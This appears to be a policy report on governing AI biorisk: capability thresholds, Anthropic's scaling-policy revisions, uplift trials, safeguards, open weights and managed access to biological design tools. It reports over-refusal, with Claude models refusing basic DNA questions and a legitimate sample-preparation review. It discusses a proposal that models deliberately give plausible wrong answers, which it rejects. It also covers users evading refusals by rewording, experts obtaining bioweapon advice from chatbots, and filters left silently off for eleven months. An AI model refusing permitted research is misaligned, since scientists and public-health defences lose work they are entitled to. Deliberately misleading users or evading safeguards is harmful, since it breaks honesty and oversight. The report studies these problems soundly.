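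Passing a test may not bring the chance that a model is dangerous below 2%. Suppose 200 of 1,000 models are dangerous, and a test catches 80% of the dangerous models but wrongly flags 10% of the safe ones. Then 40 dangerous and 720 safe models pass, so about 5.3% of the models that pass are dangerous and the filter is still worthwhile. If the test caught 95% of dangerous models, only 10 would pass, and the share would fall to about 1.4%, low enough that the company could reasonably do without the filter.

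Requiring the developer to rule out danger also gives it a reason to improve its tests, because weak tests count against it. If critics had to prove danger instead, a developer with weak tests would face fewer restrictions. However, officials would need some sign that a biological AI tool deserves close attention before they apply the standard to it.

It is less clear that Anthropic applies the standard to CB-2. gentic.news' *Anthropic's CB-2 gap shows biorisk* argues that gaps in measurement bias the findings towards "not crossed", and that intermediate warning levels would help. The site is minor, but the argument is plausible, because a company can still lack strong evidence of such an extreme capability long after it should have started preparing. The article also reports that Anthropic introduced protective measures for both levels with Claude Mythos 5, despite finding that the model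 had reached only CB-1, so the negative finding on CB-2 made less practical difference than it might have.

An intermediate level could use a measure such as the Bio Capabilities Index. SecureBio's *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment* describes this index, which combines a model's results on several biosecurity tests into one score. A rising score could require a company to begin more expensive tests, though it would not show that anyone could make a weapon.

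### When a company rewrites its own rule

A company that sets its own threshold can also change it. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) described the policy as a commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless safeguards kept the risk below acceptable levels. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026. The new version lists what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors. Separately, it makes more ambitious recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic says it cannot promise to follow alone.

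Anthropic attributed the change to a collective action problem, in which the total risk depends on what every developer does. If one developer paused while others went ahead with weaker protections, the least careful companies would set the pace of development, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic acknowledged that this situation had not yet arisen but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

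The argument has some force in biology, since an attacker refused by one model can use another of similar ability. But every developer can make the same argument, and if they all do, none will ever have to stop. It is also a much better argument against pausing than against filters, which cost relatively little regardless of what competitors do. Anthropic has kept its commitment to filters.

Anthropic still promises to delay development in some circumstances, such as when it has a clear lead over its competitors. However, this promise covers only models that cross a separate threshold for automating AI research, so a model that reached CB-2 alone would not trigger it. In other cases, the policy says only that Anthropic would "strongly consider" pausing. Anthropic also publishes a roadmap of safety goals, but GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* notes that these are not hard commitments either.

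In May 2026 Anthropic also reworded its CB-2 threshold. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that it used to cover AI that could "significantly help" the relevant attackers, and now covers AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce expertise. In August Anthropic reported that its models might give such attackers significant uplift but did not meet the new threshold. The same evidence might have met the old one.

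Anthropic says the new wording better tracks the threat it is concerned about. This may be true, because "significantly help" is vague and a model could meet it by saving a capable team some time. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary on the August report, Zvi (2026) accepts substitution for experts as a reasonable main scenario but worries about considering it alone. A model might, for example, let a team that already has a specialist work much faster. Companies need to be able to correct a badly written threshold, but they could report results under both wordings for a year or so, so that readers can see whether the model or only the rule changed.

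In an earlier revision, in October 2024, Anthropic stopped relying on tests specified in advance and instead required a positive case that a model was far enough from each threshold. It argued that fixed tests might miss new risks or indicate danger too early. *Anthropic's updated Responsible Scaling Policy*, a critique on LessWrong, objected that this left practically nothing defined beforehand and gave the final judgement to a chief executive with a strong incentive to release models. Both points are reasonable. A rule could keep a few fixed tests that always require action and let evaluators add others that can only make the rule stricter.

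### Who checks the result

Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy, make the final decision on each risk report. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps choose the board and has no financial stake in the company. They need approval from both only if the decision to go ahead depends heavily on a comparison with the risks from other developers.

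The evidence that these executives receive can be thin. *Review of the CB risk determination* found that Anthropic's conclusion on Mythos 5.1 depended mostly on human experts, possibly fewer than ten, of whom only three gave feedback on chemical weapons. The reviewers estimated that in one automated test, human participants had two to ten times the model's resources. Models often do better with more computing time, so such a test can miss an ability that a determined user would find. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* found that outsiders could clearly interpret only the automatically graded question sets, because developers published too little about their other tests.

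The same reviewers were most concerned that Anthropic had disclosed no third-party assessment of Mythos 5.1's chemical and biological risks, although outside groups had examined other risks. They cited SecureBio's external review of a recent Anthropic risk report, which describes how such an assessment could work. Assessors would see all the unpublished data behind a finding, get answers to follow-up questions and publish their own conclusions.

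METR (2026), a non-profit that tests AI models, used some unpublished material to review the part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report that covers automated research. It concluded that the report did not adequately support its finding of very low risk. The review shows that an outside reviewer can see confidential evidence and still criticise the company in public, although METR's finding was not about biology.

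Anthropic's policy requires a full external review only when a report covers a model that crosses the threshold for automating AI research and the public version of that report omits important information. The policy does not require a review when a model crosses a biological threshold. The Long-Term Benefit Trust gained the power to request a review in April 2026, but The Next Web reported in August that the Trust had not requested one.

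### Safeguards that are ready and working

Building safeguards before they are triggered shortens the delay in responding. Anthropic published its plans for ASL-3 in October 2024, about seven months before it first used them. If it had started only after the worrying test results, it would have had to delay Claude Opus 4 or release it with weaker protection.

Someone also has to check that the safeguard works everywhere. The Next Web reports that from May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's biological filters did not run on its human feedback platforms, where contractors talk to models and rate them. About 50,000 people had access, and they produced around 133 million exchanges. The same fault switched off the logging of suspicious conversations, so monitoring failed along with prevention.

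Anthropic later used another of its models to search the transcripts, and that model flagged 1,197 as high risk. Of these, 1,135 came from Anthropic's own teams or deliberate safety tests. Staff read the other 62 and found no clear misuse. Anthropic nevertheless raised its estimate of the risk its models had posed in February from very low to low, and said that similar faults were now more likely to exist elsewhere. The trigger had fired, and for eleven months the company believed it had taken the required action. An if-then rule should therefore set a date by which someone outside the team that built the safeguard confirms that it covers every route to the model.

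### What the law requires

Binding law mostly requires companies to assess risks and publish their plans, but lets them choose the triggers. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest AI developers to publish and follow a safety framework that explains how they set thresholds for catastrophic capabilities, including expert-level help with biological weapons. A company that materially changes its framework must publish and justify the new version within 30 days. The law makes some promises enforceable, but the company still decides how dangerous a model must be before restricting it. Anthropic keeps its compliance documents for such laws separate from its voluntary policy, so the wording of CB-2 is not necessarily a legal commitment.

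The European Union's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to evaluate them and reduce the risks. It presumes that a model has systemic risk once its training exceeds a certain amount of computing power. The Act sets no level of biological ability at which access must end.

The United States briefly had a trigger specific to biology. A 2023 executive order required developers to report to the government on very large models, and set the computing threshold a thousand times lower for models trained mainly on biological sequences. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. According to Forkast, a trade news site, the White House's AI framework of August 2026 excludes open-weight models from federal security review. The review therefore does not cover the releases that are hardest to reverse.

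Anthropic has proposed legislation under which a government agency would review, at least once a year, which developers the rules cover. Capability thresholds would also benefit from regular review, because a level that made sense for last year's models may be too high or too low for this year's.

### A complete rule for one tool

Suppose a university group runs a biological AI tool on its own server and hopes to publish the weights. The tool predicts a property that matters to both vaccine designers and attackers. Independent experts prepare a confidential test on which specialists score 60 out of 100. The experts judge that a tool scoring 60 would be dangerous if attackers could use it.

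The trigger has to be lower than 60, because the tool may improve while people are testing it, deciding what to do and setting up safeguards. A simple way to place it is

trigger score = danger score − monthly gain × months of delay − margin of error

If the tool gains 2 points a month, the evaluators test it every three months, an official takes half a month to decide, and managed access takes a month and a half to set up, the delay is up to five months. With a margin of error of 4 points, the trigger is 60 − 2 × 5 − 4, or 46.

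| Part of the rule | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Early sign | If the group obtains a large new dataset on the property, it tells the agency and quarterly testing begins |
| Test | Independent evaluators run the confidential test every three months and before any release of weights |
| Trigger | A score of 46 or more, or a result too unreliable to rule out such a score |
| Person who decides | A named official at a public agency, who can waive the action only in writing and with reasons |
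| Action owed | The group keeps the weights private and offers the tool through managed access |
| Deadline | The official decides within two weeks, and managed access starts within six weeks after that. If the official does nothing, the action still applies |
| Check and expiry | An outside reviewer confirms that the controls work. The restriction ends after a year unless a new test supports it |

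If the group had no managed-access system and needed a year to build one, the delay would be 15.5 months and the trigger would fall to 25. Many harmless tools might reach that score, so the rule would restrict far more research for the same protection. A government that pays for a shared access system in advance can set a higher trigger and restrict fewer scientists.

The formula assumes steady progress. A new version could jump 20 points at once, from 45, just below the trigger, to 65, which is dangerous. Regular tests would not catch this in time, so the rule also requires a test before any release of weights. A large jump in a version that stays on the server is less serious, because the group can suspend access while the official decides.

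The rule also covers only one group. If another group has already published an equally capable tool, the official should waive the restriction and send the finding to companies that make DNA to order, which may still be able to stop an attacker.

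## General-purpose AI models: evidence of uplift and the case for safeguards

OpenAI and Anthropic added biological safeguards to their models in 2025 without proof that the models were dangerous. Whether governments should now require such safeguards, or stricter ones, depends largely on uplift trials, in which researchers compare people who have AI with people who have only the internet. These trials have become larger and more careful since 2023, but their results are still mixed.

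### The first exercises

In 2023 Emily Soice and colleagues asked three small groups of students without scientific training to plan a biological attack with the help of chatbots. The researchers concluded that chatbots would make pandemic agents widely accessible. As *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* points out, no group attempted the same task with only the internet, so the exercise could not measure uplift.

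A RAND study published in 2024 tested whether chatbots help people plan biological attacks more than the internet alone does. It recruited 45 people with varying knowledge of biology and AI, formed them into 15 teams, and randomly gave each team either the internet alone or the internet and a chatbot. The plans written with a chatbot were not significantly more viable. If AI made no difference, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large 64% of the time (p = 0.64). But with so few teams, the study could have detected only a very large effect, and it used models from the summer of 2023.

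OpenAI ran a similar test of GPT-4 with 50 biology PhDs and 50 undergraduates and found no statistically significant uplift. Anthropic reported "minor uplift" from Claude 3 but did not publish its full method. The same contractor, Gryphon Scientific, took part in the RAND, OpenAI and Anthropic studies, so their broad agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among three independent studies would be. All three tested only planning, not whether anyone could carry out a plan.

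### A trial in a real laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the first large trial of practical work, held in the summer of 2025. The 153 participants had very little laboratory experience, and most were undergraduates. For eight weeks, they spent four hours a day on five tasks that together resembled making a virus from its genetic sequence. The virus they worked to produce was harmless. Seventy-seven participants, chosen at random, had the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI as well as the internet, while the other 76 had only the internet. Nobody taught either group how to do the tasks, and the staff who judged the results did not know who had used AI.

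Four participants with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) completed the three central tasks, which was the trial's main measure. With so few successes, the difference means little. The 95% confidence interval ranges from AI cutting the success rate by about three quarters to AI multiplying it by 2.6. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it, but the work proved much harder than they expected. At the observed rates, a trial of this size had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

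Several secondary results favoured AI. More participants with AI succeeded at growing cells, and they did so about six days sooner. They also got further at 21 of the 22 recorded steps. In an unplanned analysis, Hong and colleagues pooled the results of all five tasks and estimated that AI makes a novice 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The best guess is therefore a modest benefit, though no benefit remains plausible. The interval excludes the fivefold uplift that Parry and colleagues asked forecasters to consider.

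The trial was easier than a real attempt in some ways and harder in others. The researchers gave participants an equipped laboratory, the materials, and versions of the models without safety classifiers. But participants could not study at home or ask anyone for help, and they had only four hours of training in using AI. The trial did not test whether AI helps someone set up a laboratory or obtain materials.

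### Trials on a computer

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found a much larger effect on computer-based work. In the study, 57 novices worked on problems from eight sets of biology tests and had up to 13 hours for the longest. Ten participants from fields such as philosophy and English alternated between working with and without AI. The other 47, who had scientific backgrounds and could program, worked either with AI throughout or without it throughout.

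AI raised the novices' accuracy from about 5% to over 17%, a factor of about 3.5. The paper describes this as 4.16 times more accurate, but 4.16 is an odds ratio. On three of the four test sets that experts had also attempted, novices with AI did better than the experts. This comparison somewhat favors the novices, because the experts had no AI and only 15 to 30 minutes for each question. The models often scored higher alone than when novices used them, so the novices probably did not get the full benefit of the models.

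A newer and larger trial of written plans found no such benefit in biology. Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) tested an unreleased model for Amazon in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear). The 527 participants, 139 of them in biology, wrote plans for hypothetical attacks. In the biology group, 45 people planned without the model and revised their plans with it the next day, 45 never had it, and 49 had it from the start. Experts scored the plans without knowing which involved the model.

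The model produced "material uplift" only in the radiological area, and biology showed the least uplift of the four. Gupta and colleagues set a demanding standard, though. Scores had to improve by a statistically significant amount and by at least 10% of the scale, both for people who used the model from the start and for people who used it to revise an existing plan. Amazon staff led the test of Amazon's model, but the outside experts did not know who had used it, which gives some protection against bias.

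### Why good answers may not produce good laboratory work

The table shows the results for individual tasks in the two trials that recorded success directly.

| Study | Task | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hong and colleagues | Complete the three central laboratory tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% |
| Hong and colleagues | Grow cells in a laboratory | 55.3% | 68.8% |
| Zhang and colleagues | Answer virology troubleshooting questions | 5.1% | 27.7% |
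| Zhang and colleagues | Solve a long virology design problem, with the key paper supplied | 58.2% | 53.4% |

The last row suggests that much of the uplift on a computer comes from finding the right information. When Zhang and colleagues gave everyone the main scientific paper on the problem, the advantage of AI disappeared. (They also left part of the instructions out of this test by accident, so its result is less reliable than the others.)

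Test questions also remove some of the difficulty of real work, because an expert has already identified the problem, described it in the correct terms and left out irrelevant details. A novice at a bench has to notice that something is wrong, decide what to ask and judge whether the answer makes sense. Medicine provides a close parallel. The University of Oxford's *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice* (2026) describes a randomised trial in which nearly 1,300 people tried to identify illnesses from written scenarios. Although the models did very well on medical examinations, people who used them made no better decisions than those who used ordinary sources. Participants often did not know what information a model needed.

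Mistakes also matter more in a laboratory than on a test, because a wrong choice of material can ruin every step that follows. In the trial by Hong and colleagues, the models often recommended the wrong materials for assembling DNA. Participants with AI submitted their first requests sooner than the others, but were no more likely to request the correct items. Joe Torres, one of the researchers, told the Hindustan Times that the models would often "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong" (*How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*).

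Some skills are hard to put into words. Participants in both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model. A video can show how to handle equipment or what healthy cells look like, while 40% of the participants with AI never uploaded an image for the model to examine.

### What has changed since mid-2025

How far these results apply to newer models depends on why the novices failed. A better chatbot would help only a little if they lacked manual skill, but it might help a great deal if they failed because of bad advice.

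In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, a study for SecureBio and RAND, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans found evidence for the second explanation. They reviewed the laboratory trial participants' conversations with the models and found that the models frequently gave incorrect advice. The 2026 models they examined gave more accurate advice. In one example, a mid-2025 model recommended the wrong materials and the wrong approach, and a 2026 model got both right. This comparison suggests greater uplift but does not measure it, because a beginner might still have been unable to carry out the better advice.

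Scores on the virology test have risen too. The Hindustan Times reported in May 2026 that the latest models scored between 55% and 61% when working alone, about the level of teams of top virologists. Individual experts averaged 22%.

Models remain much weaker at deciding what to do next. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) tested AI agents on the records of 20 real research projects, up to the point where the scientists had to choose their next experiment. The best agents, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, met only about 41% of the criteria for a good decision. They interpreted earlier experiments well, and a one-sentence hint was often enough to show that they had the necessary knowledge. Someone who knows which hint to give may therefore gain more from these models than a novice. The test is small, and each agent attempted each task only once. *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday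 wet-lab science* (OpenAI, November 2026) covers 100 routine laboratory tasks and reports both where OpenAI's newest model has improved and where models still fall short.

Nobody appears to have repeated the laboratory trial with models from 2026. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate for leading models, partly because people are getting better at using AI and developers are building tools around the models. Their trial is good evidence that mid-2025 chatbots did not turn most beginners into capable virologists within eight weeks, but it does not rule out that late-2026 models would help them more.

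### The sceptics' case and the reply to it

*The Reality of AI and Biorisk* argues that researchers have concentrated on information gathering, which is only an early stage of an attack. When it appeared in 2024, no study had tested whether better information from AI made any later stage more likely to succeed. The paper cites estimates that only about 30,000 people worldwide have the skills and access to materials that such work requires. It recommends focusing on models built for biology instead of all general-purpose models. The laboratory trial has since tested one of the later stages, and its main result supports the sceptics.

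Olvera argues in *AI Can Help Plan a Bioweapon. Building One is Still Hard* that help with one or two steps changes an attacker's overall chance of success little. If an attacker has to complete seven steps and has a 50% chance at each, the chance of completing all seven is 0.5⁷, or about 0.8%. If AI made two of the steps 1.4 times as likely to succeed, that chance would still be only about 1.5%.

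The same arithmetic can support the opposite conclusion. If AI gave that 1.4-fold benefit at all seven steps, the chance of success would rise to about 8%, more than ten times the original figure. The conclusion therefore depends on whether AI helps with most of the steps or only with the parts that involve reading and planning. There is little sign so far that gains multiply across steps. For the three central tasks together, Hong and colleagues' model estimated only a 1.3-fold benefit, with wide uncertainty. Olvera's example also allows the attacker only one attempt at each step. With two independent attempts at each, the chance would be about 13% without AI. But retrying does not guarantee success. Hong and colleagues allowed unlimited attempts, and more than nine in ten participants still failed.

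In *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, SecureBio scientists Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak draw on about 60 years of combined laboratory experience to argue that inexperience provides less protection than sceptics suggest, because the simplest route to misuse requires only basic skills. The laboratory trial gives them some support. Growing cells was supposed to depend heavily on tacit knowledge, yet more than half of the novices without AI managed it. This weakens the sceptics' reassurance about tacit knowledge, but it also weakens the case for safeguards, because if ordinary videos are enough to teach the skill, restricting chatbots will not stop novices from learning it.

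The precautionary reply to the sceptics does not require proof that AI has already removed the barriers. Transformer notes that successful biological attacks are rare partly because the people who want to commit them seldom have the necessary expertise. Even a small increase in the number of people with both the intent and the expertise could matter, because a single successful attack might start an epidemic.

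Developers' own assessments have also become more worrying. In its June 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic stated that the model without safeguards could significantly uplift well-resourced attackers, although it judged that the model had not crossed the CB-2 threshold. None of the three trials from 2026 tests this claim, because all their participants had little or no training in biology. The claim rests on Anthropic's judgement. Companies have some interest in describing their products as powerful, but also in avoiding restrictions on them, so the statement deserves some weight.

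Reports from people who test chatbots for dangerous answers are harder to interpret. According to SFist's *Scientists Say AI Chatbots Gave Them Advice on Creating Biological Weapons* (2026), which summarises a New York Times investigation, several experts obtained detailed advice from widely available chatbots. David Relman, a Stanford microbiologist, said that one chatbot gave him ideas he had not asked for. The companies replied that such answers contain public information and do not enable real harm. These conversations have no comparison group, and experts can recognise and build on a good answer in a way that novices cannot. The reports are weak evidence of uplift but fairly good evidence that safeguards sometimes fail.

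### Refusals, classifiers and trusted access

Developers' most basic safeguard is to train a model to refuse requests that could contribute to serious harm. This costs little, but the model has to judge each request from the conversation alone, and users sometimes get round the training by rewording their requests.

Classifiers add a second check because they can block an exchange even when the model would have replied. Developers can update a classifier without retraining the model, but a stricter setting usually blocks more scientists as well as more attackers.

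Trusted-access programmes, a form of managed access, are meant to reduce that conflict by relaxing the safeguards for people whose identity and work the company has checked. For example, *Silicon meets DNA*, in the Hindustan Times, reports that Google DeepMind plans to give Britain's new AI Biosecurity Lab trusted access to its leading Gemini models and its specialised science models. Established laboratories can pass such checks easily, but students, independent researchers and small institutes abroad may find them much harder, as they already do when ordering laboratory materials.

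Zhang and colleagues suggest that plausible but wrong answers might deter an attacker better than refusals, because a refusal prompts a determined person to look elsewhere. This would be a poor general policy. A scientist given a false answer by mistake may lose months or publish an error, whereas a mistaken refusal wastes only a few minutes. People who knew that a model sometimes misled them on purpose would also have less reason to trust its correct answers.

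### What safeguards achieve and what they cost

There is little evidence of how well these measures work. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, 89.6% of participants with AI gave no sign of difficulty with the models' safeguards. That figure is not a measured failure rate, because the participants were answering test questions that a model might reasonably answer. Only 11% used Claude Opus 4, which had Anthropic's ASL-3 safeguards, so the result is weak evidence about the classifiers of late 2026.

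Amazon's study offers a more encouraging example, although it concerns radiological rather than biological threats. After Gupta and colleagues found that the model provided uplift, Amazon retrained it to resist requests for this kind of help and updated its content filter. In a second test, the model no longer exceeded the thresholds. The paper does not report how many legitimate requests the new version refused.

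Refusals clearly affect some legitimate research. *Asking open models about molecular biology* (2026) describes how Claude models had at times refused basic questions about DNA. It also reports a September 2026 test, run with the molecular biologist Joshua Quick, in which several models were asked to review research on a technique for preparing patient samples so that sequencing could find the pathogens in them. Claude Opus 5.5 refused on biosecurity grounds, while the older Opus 5 answered. One question cannot establish how often this happens. But governments need better sequencing of patient samples to prepare for an attack, so refusing to help with this research weakens defences against the attacks that the refusals are meant to prevent.

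By a rough calculation, a filter is worthwhile if it prevents more than 2.5% of the expected harm from AI uplift. If 100,000 biologists each meet 20 mistaken refusals a year, lose ten minutes to each, and value their time at $60 an hour, the refusals cost about $20 million a year. The survey by Parry and colleagues implied about 400 extra expected deaths a year if AI made novices five times as likely to succeed. If there is a one in four chance that current models have reached that level, the expected harm is 100 deaths a year, or $800 million at Righetti's valuation.

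The figures for refusals are invented, and lost minutes are not the only cost. If mistaken refusals led researchers to abandon useful projects and the true cost were $400 million, the filter would have to prevent half of the harm, which is much less plausible. The calculation supports filtering a small set of dangerous requests much more strongly than it supports blocking whole areas of virology. It also gives companies good reason to keep reducing false alarms, as Anthropic did when it cut mistaken blocks by about 85%.

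A better trial could replace much of this guesswork. Researchers could randomly assign people to use the same model with or without its safeguards, and ask some to attempt harmless stand-ins for dangerous work and others to do ordinary research. The results would show how much the safeguards hinder each kind of work. Hong and colleagues, by contrast, had no group that used the models with classifiers switched on.

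### Open-weight models that are only months behind

Safeguards on a closed model do little to limit a capability that open models also have. Opus 5.5 refused the question about patient samples, but four leading open-weight models answered it. Quick gave the best of these answers 85%, compared with 75% for Opus 5's. The answer from one of the four, made by the Chinese company DeepSeek, cost five cents. The author reports that unmodified open models consistently answer his questions about biology.

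Open models reduce both the disruption to research from safeguards on closed models and the protection those safeguards provide, because a researcher or an attacker who is refused could get an equally good answer elsewhere within minutes. Safeguards on closed models matter mainly for capabilities that open models do not yet have.

Open models generally trail the best closed ones by some months, so such safeguards protect against each new capability for only a limited time. The like-for-like survey figure is 850 expected deaths avoided per year of protection. At that rate, the safeguards would avoid at most 425 expected deaths if an equally capable open model appears after six months, and about 140 if it appears after two. These numbers are too high for filters alone, since the survey figure covers a wider package of measures.

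A company that discovers a dangerous capability in its closed model has early warning of what open models will soon be able to do. It could share that finding with governments, suppliers of laboratory materials and developers of open models before open models catch up. If it only blocks the answers and keeps the finding to itself, it wastes much of the benefit of having that time.

Governments could also ask developers to test open-weight models before release and to withhold the weights of any that cross a danger threshold. This would protect people for longer than a filter on a closed model, but it would be more disruptive to researchers, who use open models because they are cheap, can run on private data and do not change without notice. A restriction in one country would also achieve little if developers elsewhere published equally capable models. The case for withholding weights is therefore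 strongest when a model is clearly ahead of every open alternative, and weak when it only matches them.

### The five questions for general-purpose models

The worst plausible harm is an epidemic, which is a reason to favour prevention. How close AI models are to helping someone cause one depends on the task. Current models already help novices with digital problems, but nobody has shown that they help novices complete practical work, and no public trial has tested how much they help trained teams.

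If safeguards prove too weak after release, a developer can tighten the filters on a closed model within days but cannot recall published weights.

Governments that rely on laboratory trials may be warned too late. Hong and colleagues began their trial in June 2025 and published it in February 2026, by which time developers had released newer models. Cheaper tests can be ready before a release, but they poorly predict what people achieve in the laboratory. Among safeguards, a narrow filter with an exception for verified researchers burdens legitimate users little, broad refusals burden them more, and withholding open weights may deprive many of them of a tool.

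On this evidence, governments can reasonably require narrow safeguards on the most capable closed models now, and tests before anyone publishes the weights of similarly capable models. The evidence does not justify blocking ordinary biology or restricting open models that are no more capable than those already public. Another laboratory trial, with current models and more people, would do the most to change this judgement. By a standard calculation, it would need about 320 participants in each group, roughly four times as many as Hong and colleagues had, to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the completion rate from 6.6% to 13.2%. A large gain would strengthen the case for withholding weights, while if there were almost none, companies could relax some of their filters.

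## Biological AI tools: open release, managed access and control of data

Safeguards on chatbots depend on a few large companies that keep the most capable models on their own servers, whereas biological AI tools mostly come from small groups that publish their work for others to download. Epoch AI's *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models* covers 1,196 models released since about September 2024, nearly all of them specialised. Universities produced the vast majority, and 29% of the models with a known origin involved organisations from more than one country. GovAI points out that voluntary rules are harder to sustain among so many developers, some of whom might move abroad to avoid a strict law.

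These tools are also cheap to build by the standards of AI. Among those whose training compute Epoch AI could estimate, the smallest took about a day to train on one specialised chip, and the largest cost millions of dollars. Even the largest used only about a hundredth of the computing power used to train leading general-purpose models.

A biological AI tool's danger does not depend closely on the computing power used to train it. *Risk Mitigation for Biological Design Tools* (Rivera, 2025), a paper for an American research consortium, compares two protein models against the computing threshold for biological models that the United States dropped in January 2025. AlphaFold 3, which predicts protein structures, was just above the threshold. RFdiffusion, which designs proteins that do not exist in nature, used less than one six-hundredth as much computing power and would have fallen below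 the threshold, although Rivera thinks it could create greater hazards.

Most developers of biological AI tools share at least part of what they make. Of the models Epoch AI lists, 58% come with public code for running them, 46% with public training data and 23% with open weights. Just 3.8% are available only through an online interface. The figure for weights understates how open the field is. Carter and Butchello (2026) note in *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools*, a paper for NTI, that someone with the code, the data and enough computing power can train an equivalent model.

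This openness supports much useful work. Nearly half of the models deal with proteins or small molecules, and researchers have used such tools to speed up the design of antibodies and antivenoms. About one in five models builds on an earlier one, and 58 build on a single family of protein models, ESM-2. Restricting one popular model could therefore disrupt dozens of harmless projects.

Biological AI tools are harder to test for danger than chatbots. An evaluator can check a chatbot's answers against what experts already know. GovAI notes that testing a biological tool may involve finding out whether it can produce a dangerous design that nobody has seen before, and confirming that the design is dangerous could require making it. Assessors therefore rely heavily on published descriptions of the tools. The Global Risk Index chose its Red tools this way.

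### What the tools could design in 2025

In 2025 the National Academies examined three possible misuses of biological AI tools, each more complex than the last. They found that the tools were best at designing the agents that would cause the least widespread harm.

The tools could already design single molecules, including toxins. The National Academies expected any resulting harm to be local, not an epidemic.

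Making an existing pathogen more harmful was much harder. *AI-Enabled Biological Design and the Risks of Synthetic Biology* (2026), a University of Virginia commentary on the report, explains that some models could predict a narrow property, such as whether a variant of a particular virus would escape antibodies. But a pathogen's ability to spread and cause disease depends on many interactions between its parts, its host and the pressures of evolution. The models could not capture all of these, partly because scientists had too little good data to train them on.

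No AI tool could design a new virus from scratch, and the National Academies knew of no dataset that could be used to train one to do this. But they said this capability would increase the risk of an epidemic more than any other they considered.

The National Academies found that AI helped more with ideas and designs than with making and testing them, though better automated laboratories might change that. This evidence reasonably supported monitoring most tools and directing any restrictions at models and data that could lead to whole pathogens.

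### Viruses that infect bacteria

Part of that assessment soon looked less certain. In September 2025 researchers from Stanford University and the Arc Institute, a non-profit research organisation, released a preliminary paper on using AI to design bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria). *Science* published the study in August 2026. According to Scientific American's *AI just created a virus not found in nature*, two models trained on the genomes of more than two million bacteriophages generated thousands of designs. The researchers made nearly 300 of them, and 16 worked.

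The researchers hope that such viruses will help treat infections that antibiotics no longer cure. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to generative design of bacteriophages with genome language models*, the microbiologist Simon Clarke noted that three of the new viruses outcompeted the natural virus they were based on. Several also overcame bacterial resistance to the original.

The study shows that AI can write a complete but very small genome whose parts work together. It does not clearly contradict the National Academies, because the models worked from a known virus instead of starting from scratch. Scientific American's *Scientists are using AI to design new viruses. Should they be?* reports that the results were more than 90% similar to existing bacteriophages. Still, the gap between designing a molecule and designing a virus now looks smaller than it did in early 2025.

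The result is much weaker evidence about human pathogens. Gavi's *AI‑designed viruses are a test of whether biosecurity can keep pace* states that the study does not show AI can design a pandemic virus, and Clarke knew of no work that had used the method to generate human pathogens. The researchers had an unusually favourable case, with a tiny, well-studied genome, plentiful data and a host that is easy to grow. Laboratories can test quickly and safely whether a virus kills harmless bacteria, but not whether it would spread among people.

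The success rate was also low, at about 5% of the designs that the researchers made. Simon Jackson, who leads a bacteriophage research group in New Zealand, pointed out that half of the working viruses had acquired mutations, so natural evolution may have helped. Jordi García Ojalvo, a systems biologist in Barcelona, considers the risk lower than with chatbots because scientists must test the designs one by one. He also doubts that the success rate will improve dramatically, since the data available to such models will remain limited.

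Patrick Cai, a genome scientist in Manchester, expects the next challenge to be much larger genomes. Allison Berke of RAND told Scientific American that researchers do not have a good sense of how long it would take to get from the first signs of an ability to design viruses to the full ability, or whether it could take as little as six months or a year. This uncertainty matters for policy because developers often release biological AI models openly. The bacteriophage study is a good reason to assess any successor model trained on human viruses before its release, but not to restrict protein models in general.

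### How managed access would work

Carter and Butchello propose matching access to risk at four levels. Their framework distinguishes giving someone the full model from letting them use it through an application programming interface (API), a connection that keeps the model on the developer's computers.

| Risk level | Example of a tool | Who may have the full model | Who may use it through an API |
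|---|---|---|---|
| 1, very low | Predicts whether a protein will interact with other molecules | Anyone | Anyone |
| 2, low | Learns general patterns from many organisms, without laboratory confirmation | Identifiable users with a legitimate affiliation | Anyone |
| 3, medium | Designs variants of a virus used in gene therapy and probably does not work for other viruses | Such users, if they also have a reason to need the tool | Identifiable users with a legitimate affiliation |
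| 4, high | Learns from high-risk pathogens and new experiments on their variants | Such users, if they have a specific project that requires the tool | Such users, if they have a reason to need the tool |

API users face lighter checks because the developer keeps control of the model and can monitor its use. Three features can push a tool to a higher level: new experimental data that nobody else has, an ability to produce working designs unlike anything in nature, and usefulness across many organisms.

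The checks become stricter at each level. An email address and evidence of an affiliation are enough for the full version of a level 2 tool. At level 3, the provider would confirm the person's identity, perhaps by video call, and look for signs of scientific work such as publications. At level 4, it would also examine the project, for example by reading a grant document. Even these checks are less strict than those DNA suppliers often apply to orders for sequences resembling those of a dangerous pathogen.

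Under the framework, either the developers or a shared platform checks the users. Developers choose the risk level, ideally with help from biosecurity experts, so those who want to publish openly have a reason to choose a low one. Carter and Butchello acknowledge that no established methods exist for assigning the levels and that many developers lack the expertise to do it. A funder could reduce both problems by requiring a second opinion for any tool that involves human pathogens.

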